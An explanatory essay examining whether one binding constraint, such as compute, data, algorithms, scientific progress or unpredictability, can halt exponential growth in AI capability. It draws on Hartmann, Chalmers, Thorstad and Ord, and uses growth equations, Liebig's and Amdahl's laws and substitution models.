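# Is one constraint enough to stop exponential growth in AI capability? Compute, algorithms, data, science and predictability

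## The argument that one limit is enough

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until their ability far exceeds that of humans. Accounts of it often assume exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, objected that a single constraint is enough to end such growth. He named compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world as possible constraints. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of an academic paper that makes a related objection, compares AI progress to liquid leaving a bottle, where the narrow neck sets the speed however wide the rest of the bottle is.

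### What goes into an AI system

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by training it further on material from one field or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

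Running a trained model, for example when a user asks it to plan a trip, is called inference. Inference also needs computation, and lately it has needed much more. "Reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on mathematics and science questions when they use more computation for those steps.

Compute, algorithms and data drive progress in these models. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training models, running them and doing experiments on them. More of it lets developers train larger models on larger datasets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. Researchers track them through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same level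 of capability with half the training compute. The report says this efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year, a wide range taken from a 2024 study. Data is what models learn from, and both its quantity and its quality matter. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. These are growth rates for inputs and don't measure how fast ability grows.

The work of improving the inputs is called AI research and development, or AI R&D. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, sorts this work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. According to Epoch AI's summary, the researchers' descriptions suggest that thinking up and planning research is vital but takes little of a project's time compared with engineering, such as coding and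 debugging. Experiments usually involve training or testing a model, so research also uses compute. R&D accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

AI systems already do some of this work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 and reported that some observers take the trend as evidence that fully automated AI R&D is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D.

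### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might take over their own design is much older than the systems that now make it practical. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built by 2000.

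Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and greater intelligence brings greater skill at design, the machine can build something more intelligent than anything its makers could have built. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that. AI researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

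Chalmers, a philosopher, also identified the assumption that the argument depends on most. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, fifty generations multiply the starting level by about 117. But he noted that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Improvement would then never stop, but all the generations together would add only about 21 per cent to the starting level. Chalmers also accepted that the laws of physics rule out unlimited growth, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for machines to become far more intelligent than humans.

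### Hartmann's premises

Hartmann published his essay on 31 May 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post. He has a PhD in computational neuroscience, but he opened by saying that he had little experience with AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had done little more than read the book *Superintelligence* and listen to the *80,000 Hours* podcast, and he warned that he might overlook arguments obvious to specialists. He granted that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen or manipulate the media, but he thought an "exponential takeoff", in which a human-level system improves itself through a feedback loop until it becomes a superintelligence, was very improbable.

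Set out in order, his argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing grows exponentially forever. Bacteria multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish.
2. To forecast exponential growth in AI is to claim that no constraint will bind, in other words that none will come to set the pace. This is a stronger claim than the claim that some constraint will.
3. There are at least five candidates: compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world.
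4. These constraints bind at about the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", which is to say within a factor of ten or so.
5. AI will therefore grow logistically, along an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling lies near the level of a very intelligent human who holds all of human knowledge in their head.

Hartmann expected readers to accept premise 1 immediately, but he saw that it settles little by itself. If growth stopped only after AI had used up the resources of the universe, the limit would come too late to matter. He therefore spent most of the essay trying to work out when the curve flattens.

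### How the five limits connect

Each of the five proposed limits rules out a way around the one before it. Hartmann began with compute. Growth in processing power had made modern AI possible, and he thought that growth was running out. His evidence was the slowing of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2015 Intel's chief executive had said that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years, and Wikipedia reported that most forecasters expected the law to end by around 2025. The cost of memory and storage had fallen exponentially for most of fifty years, but that decline also seemed to him to be nearing its limits.

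If chips stop improving, better algorithms might still get more out of existing chips. Hartmann acknowledged that the record so far supported this possibility. In 2020 OpenAI had shown that the compute needed for a given result was falling exponentially, with no sign of levelling off. But he argued that the compute needed must have a minimum, since a billion parameters cannot be trained with a single subtraction. He expected the gains to shrink well before that point, and cited sorting algorithms as a precedent. The large improvement came between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort in 2002 were only slightly better.

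Hartmann argued that even if compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving, data would limit the gains, because DeepMind had shown in 2022 that extra compute is only worthwhile with extra data. Without more data, faster chips and more efficient algorithms would give "the current models faster, not better". A brilliant person who grows up in the rainforest will know a lot about plants but will not discover quantum physics, and neither will an AI trained only on pictures of trees. He guessed that developers had already used perhaps a tenth of all books and the internet, and he assumed that each equal step in performance requires multiplying the data by some factor. If that factor is ten, the remaining nine tenths are enough for only one more step. He thought that recording everyone's daily life with cameras and microphones would add little, because written language already condenses what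 people have learned.

AI might also produce new data for itself, which Hartmann took to mean producing new knowledge. An AI could generate many good hypotheses, but they must be tested in the physical world, and tests take time. He noted that scientific papers had multiplied while breakthroughs in many fields had become rarer, and he cited Eroom's law, the observation that drug discovery keeps getting harder. He did not think simulation would solve this problem. Programs mastered Go, chess and StarCraft by playing millions of simulated games, but those simulations included everything that mattered to the game. A simulation of the real world contains only what people already know how to put into it, which is why robots trained in simulation so often fail outside it. He conceded that many copies of an AI could learn faster by working in parallel and pooling their results, but each copy would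 still have to wait for its own actions and measurements to finish.

Hartmann's fifth limit, unpredictability, answers the remaining objection that an AI could outwit humans without any new knowledge, by combining everything they already know. Hartmann argued that in complex systems small differences in the starting state have large effects later, and no one can measure the whole state, so even a system a thousand times smarter than a human would be guessing after a while, much as weather forecasters are after a few days. Unlike the first four limits, which apply to how intelligent an AI can become, unpredictability limits what it can do with its intelligence, so its power would grow logistically even if its intelligence did not.

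He acknowledged that his case is less quantitative and more "hand-wavy" from the data section onward, and that the argument from unpredictability is the most hand-wavy.

### Replies in the comments

The discussion below the essay began with the argument about algorithms. A commenter called titotal mostly agreed with Hartmann, but observed that current AI needs far more data than a human does to learn the same thing, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible. Hartmann replied that he too had felt the algorithm argument was the weakest of the five. In its defence, he said that convolutional neural networks, a common design for processing images, had existed since the 1980s, and that he would be a bit surprised if forty years of work had missed some huge improvement. But he added that the brain runs on about 12 watts while OpenAI fills server farms, so "somewhere there must be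 huge efficiency gains". He suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, that biological hardware may do more than artificial neurons capture, or that the field may be using the wrong architecture.

Thomas Larsen made the objection that matters most for the conclusion. He agreed that the exponential would not last forever and that growth would probably follow an S-curve, but he expected the curve "to top out at far stronger than human level" because the brain has physical limits that computers do not share. Neurons fire between 1 and 100 times a second, much slower than computers run, and the birth canal limits the size of the human head. He also argued that the scaling laws behind Hartmann's data premise, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data, describe one kind of algorithm and so do not rule out a better one. Humans learn from much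 less data than language models do, which Larsen took as proof that more efficient learning is possible.

Hartmann replied that if evolution pre-trained the brain, humans are weaker evidence of efficient learning than they seem, but he conceded that someone would probably find an algorithm that learns more from its data. He relied instead on the later steps of the argument, that once an AI had absorbed everything in writing, it would have to produce new knowledge, which is much slower than absorbing what exists. Another commenter, blueberry, argued that even without humans in the loop, an AI that improved exponentially would have to gather information from the world and test its ideas there at exponentially increasing speed, and blueberry could think of no way for it to do that.

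Others doubted that the evidence supported so firm a conclusion. SteveZ saw little data for or against broad claims such as a natural limit to knowledge, and did not see how such claims could rule out any particular endpoint. Marcel D thought the essay might show that exponential takeoff was unsupported, but not that it was a myth. Hartmann conceded that the title was "a bit of a clickbait" and returned to premise 2. He argued that exponential takeoff would require growth to have no constraints, whereas a single constraint would be enough to stop it, and that constraint might not be on his list.

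Nobody in this exchange defended endless exponential growth, nor had Chalmers. The dispute is over premise 2, that a single binding constraint is enough, and premise 4, that the constraints bind near the human level. Premise 2 depends on how the inputs to AI combine, particularly whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. A reader can accept the S-curve and still reject premise 4, as Larsen did, and the progress of AI since May 2023 is directly relevant to that premise.

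## What it means for intelligence to grow exponentially

The dispute between Hartmann and his critics depends partly on what "exponential" means. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant percentage in each period. Some quantities grow more slowly than that and still never reach a ceiling, while others grow faster. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is also unclear what growth by a constant percentage would mean for it.

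### Shapes of growth

Models of an intelligence explosion usually link the speed at which AI capability rises to the level it has already reached, because a more capable system can do more of the work of building the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, began with the form of this link that economists typically use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of the AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The exponent r determines how strongly the rate depends on A. Doubling A leaves the rate unchanged if r is 0, doubles it if r is 1, and quadruples it if r is 2.

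If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If r is 1/2, growth is quadratic, and over long periods capability rises with the square of elapsed time. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If r is above 1, growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity, at a date by which capability passes every finite level.

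The table shows how much the exponent matters. Every curve in it starts at a level of 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 per year.

| Exponent r | Shape | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 9 years | 999 years | 999,999 years |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 4.3 years | 61 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
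| 2 | Vertical asymptote after 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years |

The quadratic case shows a gap in Hartmann's argument. When r is 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth is not exponential, but capability still eventually passes any given level. Growth is also slower than exponential but unbounded for every other exponent below 1, including negative ones. Hartmann started from the premise that nothing grows exponentially forever and concluded that AI will level off. A constraint that lowered r from 1 to 1/2 would be consistent with his premise, yet capability would still grow without limit, so his conclusion needs separate evidence that capability is bounded.

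Growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to matter. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each generation's gain is half the one before, so capability has a ceiling. If the nth generation instead added 10 per cent divided by n (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), capability would have no ceiling, but it would take about 620 generations to double.

Exponential growth can be slow. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes 70 years to double. Progress can also be dangerously fast without being exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

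Ord's main mathematical point is that super-exponential growth does not always lead to an asymptote. If dA/dt equals A log A, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential. It squares itself at equal intervals, so starting from 10 it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every date. To test for an asymptote, Ord adds up the time needed for every small step upward, which is the size of the step divided by the rate of growth at that level. There is an asymptote if the total time for the climb to infinity is finite, as it is when dA/dt equals A² but not when it equals A log A.

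Ord suggests that growth like A log A might arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Such growth is super-exponential but has no asymptote, and in the simple equation it occupies only a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. But he argues that it becomes the normal case once the model includes the generation time, which is the time one turn of the self-improvement loop takes.

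Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Modellers use a curve that rises to infinity because it may fit part of the path better than an exponential, and they expect it to stop fitting before the asymptote. It would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability, because it climbs so steeply.

### Growth with a ceiling

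Logistic growth, the kind that Hartmann predicted, needs an extra term in the equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term is tiny and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel. The percentage growth rate falls linearly as A rises, from 90 per cent of its unconstrained value at a tenth of the ceiling to 50 per cent at half the ceiling and zero at the ceiling.

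Suppose capability would double every 4 months if nothing held it back, which makes the growth rate k about 0.173 per month. Capability reaches half the ceiling after ln(K/A₀ − 1)/k months, where K is the ceiling and A₀ is today's level. This takes about 13 months if the ceiling is 10 times today's level, and about 80 months if it is a million times today's level. Raising the ceiling by a factor of 100,000 adds only about five and a half years. In both cases, capability takes another 13 months to get from half the ceiling to nine tenths of it.

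Both curves are logistic, so exponential growth ends on both. But on the lower curve capability never exceeds ten times today's level, while on the higher one it passes that level in little more than a year and keeps doubling for several years afterwards.

The early part of the curve does little to show which ceiling applies. After four years on the higher curve, capability would be about 4,000 times today's level, yet the ceiling would have slowed growth by only 0.4 per cent. Someone who could measure the growth rate to within 10 per cent would not notice a ceiling until capability had reached a tenth of it, about 13 months before the halfway point. So a long record of steady exponential growth is equally weak evidence for and against a ceiling a few doublings away. The case for a nearby ceiling has to come from knowledge of what would cause it.

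### What is growing

These equations treat capability as a number. For bacteria in a dish, that number is the count of cells, but Ord sees two problems with assigning a number to intelligence. First, people disagree about what to measure. Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, which tests of existing skills might not measure. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking alone wouldn't determine whether growth is linear or exponential, because that depends on how much more intelligent each system is than the one below it.

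The same improvement can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as chess ratings show. In the Elo system, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player, and an 800-point gap means a hundred to one. An Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. If a chess program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

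The choice of scale affects arguments about an intelligence explosion. The Princeton CITP post graphed computer chess ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. The post suggested that designing machines might be like chess, with exponential improvements in the designer producing only linear improvements in the designs. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

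Ord responds to claims of this kind that the same chess record could equally show exponential progress if plotted as strength instead of ratings. The straight line on the graph is therefore not evidence of diminishing returns until someone gives a reason to prefer ratings to strength. Ord's point does not prove that machine design has better returns than the post supposed.

Some conclusions hold for both a measure and its logarithm. If a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, or levels off, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale therefore matters less for whether AI has a ceiling than for whether its growth is exponential. But the distance to the ceiling does depend on the scale, so nobody can test Hartmann's guess that the limits bind within a factor of ten or so of the human level without first choosing one. In chess strength, a factor of ten is 400 rating points, enough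 for the better player to be expected to win about ten games out of eleven. On a scale of memory or calculating speed, computers passed ten times the human level long ago.

Two measures of general AI capability are in common use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark tends to become useless for tracking progress within one to three years, because the best models reach top scores. The index is therefore designed to compare old and new models even if no single test suits both. Epoch AI compares models that have taken several of the same tests, works out how difficult the tests are relative to each other, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones.

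The unit of the index is arbitrary, so a score has no meaning by itself. Differences between scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI, since a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. But a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 50 per cent more capable than one with a score of 100, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

The other measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held and the index rose by 15 points every year, the time horizon would double every 4 months. The same models' growth would be linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon.

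A time horizon could also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening to the AI. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. In a simplified model, an AI has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If the chance is 10 per cent, the AI gets through about 6.6 hours of work half the time. If it is 1 per cent, the figure is 69 hours, and if it is 0.1 per cent, 693 hours. At zero the horizon is infinite, so a plot of the horizon would shoot up towards a vertical asymptote while the success rate just reached 100 per cent.

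METR's current tasks take humans at most 16 hours, so the measured horizon cannot go to infinity, but Ord's point would hold even without that limit. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never fails at the kind of tasks in the test, which are mostly routine professional computer work. The AI might still be unable to learn continually, learn from few examples or be creative. Another AI might also be much better at the same kind of work, by solving harder problems or using far less compute.

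### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defined three levels of intelligence for his version of Good's argument. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

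The step from AI to AI+ relies on how engineers are likely to build AI. If they program it or train it through machine learning, they can probably improve the program or the training soon afterwards. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, that skill at design rises in proportion to intelligence. This resembles the case where r is 1 in Ord's equation, except that Chalmers counted in generations of machines, so how fast capability grows over the years depends on how long each generation takes.

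Chalmers recognised that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as the logarithm. When a measure grows by 10 per cent each generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the logarithm's percentage gains shrink. He therefore limited the argument to measures that match intuitive judgements of intelligence closely enough for "far greater than human" to keep its ordinary meaning.

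Chalmers's argument requires exponential growth only until AI reaches superintelligence, which he suggested might mean a hundred times human intelligence. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, that takes 49 generations, after which the proportionality thesis could fail without affecting the conclusion. Hartmann's observation that exponential growth always ends is therefore an objection to Chalmers only if growth ends within those 49 generations.

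Chalmers also gave a version that does without general intelligence. It needs only some ability that increases the capacity to create systems with more of that same ability, such as skill at programming. This ability could explode, and other abilities would follow to the extent that they are linked to it. The version shows more clearly what could go wrong, and Chalmers divided the possible obstacles into three groups:

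- Structural obstacles would prevent the loop from running. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish after the first few generations.
- Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to a narrow skill. Machines might become ever better at programming, for example, without becoming better at science or at solving social problems.
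- Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using the abilities they have. Disasters and shortages of resources belong here, as do laws against building such systems and a simple lack of desire to build them.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thought that if one did not happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation or active prevention. He left open how closely different abilities are correlated. That question matters because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance may plateau on other tasks. Even unlimited efficiency might then leave an AI worse than humans at some things.

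To defend the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average human. He thought their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing produced a computer and the average human produced "nothing of importance". A 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

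In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, found this far too little evidence for so strong a claim. He accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejected the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude.

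Thorstad argued that Turing's case cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement, because it comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also accused Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers.

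The objection to relying on a single moment is sound, and Ord's mathematics supports it. Whether growth leads to an asymptote depends on returns along the whole path, so strong returns later can make up for weak ones at one stage. The objection applies to sceptics as well, because a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Ord still accepts such a measurement as some evidence.

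Thorstad argued, partly from the history of research in other fields, that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies devoted ever more labour and capital to them. Thorstad attributed the decline to the problems rather than the people working on them, so he expected AI researchers to face it too.

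AI researchers differ from human ones because an improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the research workforce. As Thorstad acknowledged, many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. The outcome in these models depends on whether the growing workforce can outweigh those diminishing returns. If it cannot, progress slows but, under a simple power law, doesn't reach a ceiling. Thorstad himself thought that diminishing returns might not severely threaten modest advances beyond current knowledge.

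Years before Thorstad's paper, Chalmers had answered a related objection from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of his commentators. McDermott had pointed out that ever smaller improvements can add up to a finite total, and that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that more intelligent systems would probably find new methods instead of extending a single one. He added that even if algorithms were close to their limits, greater speed and numbers might be enough, since a system that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. Still, he admitted that he had no conclusive argument. He thought an explosion might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

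Thorstad also argued that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Building factories and generating electricity also take time. These bottlenecks limit how quickly AI can improve, but do not by themselves limit how capable it can become. The physical constraints he listed come closer to limiting capability itself, because the transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom. But Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits, and Thorstad did not estimate how intelligent AI could become before reaching them.

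Thorstad also objected that exponential growth in computing power need not produce exponential growth in intelligence. He cited research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power had produced at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises so much more slowly than computing power, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows super-exponentially.

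The results for chess and Go use Elo ratings, so they depend on the choice of a logarithmic scale. Thorstad anticipated that defenders might object to his measures and invited them to propose others that show consistent exponential growth, since he had found none of the existing proposals plausible. A year later, METR published its time horizon, which Ord describes as growing exponentially or perhaps faster. This partly meets the challenge, but the horizon covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, and Ord doubts that it is the right tool for detecting an intelligence explosion. The objection about transistors is harder to answer by changing the scale, because anyone who claims that intelligence has grown by a factor of millions must explain why that growth should bring an equal gain in the ability to design AI.

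All these objections rest on Thorstad's view that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary the claim is depends on the growth it assumes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. His key assumption is that improvement becomes easier in proportion to the intelligence already achieved. If the effort AI puts into improving itself also grows in proportion to its intelligence, the result is Ord's equation with r equal to 2. Bostrom supported his key assumption by supposing that AI capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that effort had risen steeply, as the semiconductor record shows, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence.

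Those replies are strong objections to Bostrom's model but weaker ones to Chalmers's conclusion, which requires much slower growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a hundredfold in a little over 13 years, well within the decades that Chalmers allowed. Thorstad considered ordinary exponential growth often too slow to count as an explosion, and noted that at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. The remaining question is whether AI can improve AI enough to sustain even exponential growth without ever more outside help.

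*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the strength of the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while human labour and compute stay fixed. If the pace of further improvement then rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential. If it rises by more, AI progress accelerates by itself, and if it rises by less, progress slows. The elasticity plays the same role as r in Ord's equation, but it may change as AI advances.

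They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research and development at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this calculation rough and highly uncertain, and see signs that the figure is rising. If the 9 per cent estimate is right, progress would slow once companies stopped adding researchers and compute, but that slowdown alone would not imply a ceiling.

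## When a single constraint stops growth

A single constraint can stop exponential growth, but only if four conditions hold:

- The constrained input is essential, so that there is no progress without it.
- Nothing else can take its place.
- Its supply does not itself keep growing.
- The resulting limit lies below the level of capability that matters.

When Hartmann says one constraint is enough, he assumes that the conditions about the input hold. He separately claims that the limits bind near the human level, which is the condition about the level. A constraint that meets only some of these conditions can slow growth or change its shape without stopping it.

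### The law of the minimum

The clearest case of a single constraint stopping growth comes from farming. In the nineteenth century the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the rule that a crop's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the plant's needs. If a field lacks phosphorus, extra nitrogen won't increase the harvest. Textbooks often illustrate Liebig's law of the minimum with a barrel whose staves have different lengths, so that it holds water only up to the top of the shortest one.

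For two inputs, the law is:

output = min(A, B)

A and B are the amounts of output that each input could support if the other were plentiful. If B stops growing, output can't rise above B, however fast A grows. Hartmann's petri dish is an example, where the bacteria stop multiplying because they run out of room.

The inputs to AI have been growing at different rates. Suppose A grows fivefold a year and B grows 1.5-fold, and B starts out 100 times as plentiful as A. For the first 3.8 years A is the scarcer input, so output grows fivefold a year, doubling every five months, and reaches about 470 times its starting level. Then B becomes the binding constraint, and output grows only 1.5-fold a year, taking more than 20 months to double.

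Extra A would now add nothing, so B is fully binding. Yet output is still growing exponentially and has no ceiling. It would rise a further thousandfold in the next 17 years. Exponential growth in output would end only if B stopped growing exponentially. If B rose by the same amount every year, output would grow linearly and still eventually pass any given level. Output would level off only if B levelled off.

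More capable AI may also increase the supply of its own inputs. In Cunningham and colleagues' models of self-improvement, more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more compute and data. An input that looks fixed over one year may therefore grow over ten.

### Amdahl's law

A similar rule applies to time. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot be spread over many processors limits how much faster the whole program can run. Suppose a job takes ten hours and engineers can speed up nine of them. If they make that part ten times faster, it takes 0.9 hours, the whole job takes 1.9 hours, and the overall speed-up is 5.3. If they make it a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2. Even if that part took no time at all, one hour of work would remain, so the job could never run more than ten times faster. In general:

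speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that engineers can speed up, and n is how many times faster they make that part. As n grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks relied on this arithmetic.

The limit depends on the share of slow work, which people can sometimes change. If someone found a way to skip half of the remaining hour, the maximum speed-up would double to 20. Amdahl's law also applies to a job of fixed size. A laboratory that can work at most ten times faster can still complete any number of projects if it has enough time.

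### Inputs that can partly replace each other

Liebig's law allows no substitution between inputs, but AI research allows some. A team short of compute can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team with plenty of compute can try more ideas with less thought about each. Cunningham and colleagues explain that whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the others. The possible bottlenecks they list are human labour, data, and the compute for experiments, training and inference. Human labour could hold AI research back, for example, if AI agents did most of the work but lacked the "taste" to choose good ideas.

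Economists often describe partial substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs of equal weight it is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y can stand for the pace at which AI software improves, L for research labour (human or AI) and C for compute. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes and Y is their average. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the function approaches Liebig's law. At ρ = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is Y = √(L × C), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function.

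*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post, applies this function to AI research. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress driven by better algorithms while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. To find the greatest speed-up that labour alone could bring, set L and C to 1 today, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. Then hold C at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. At ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L. Labour's term disappears from the formula, which leaves:

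greatest speed-up = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 the exponent is 5, and 2⁵ = 32. If ρ is zero or positive, Y rises with L without a cap. The table also shows how quickly research approaches each cap.

| ρ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No cap |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
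| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small change in ρ near zero can determine whether the research speed-up has a cap. With ten times the labour, research speeds up 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, a gap that would be hard to detect in practice. As labour grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 32-fold at ρ = −0.2 but keeps growing at ρ = 0. Estimates from other industries would put the cap between about 2-fold and 100-fold, and researchers disagree about how well those estimates apply to AI.

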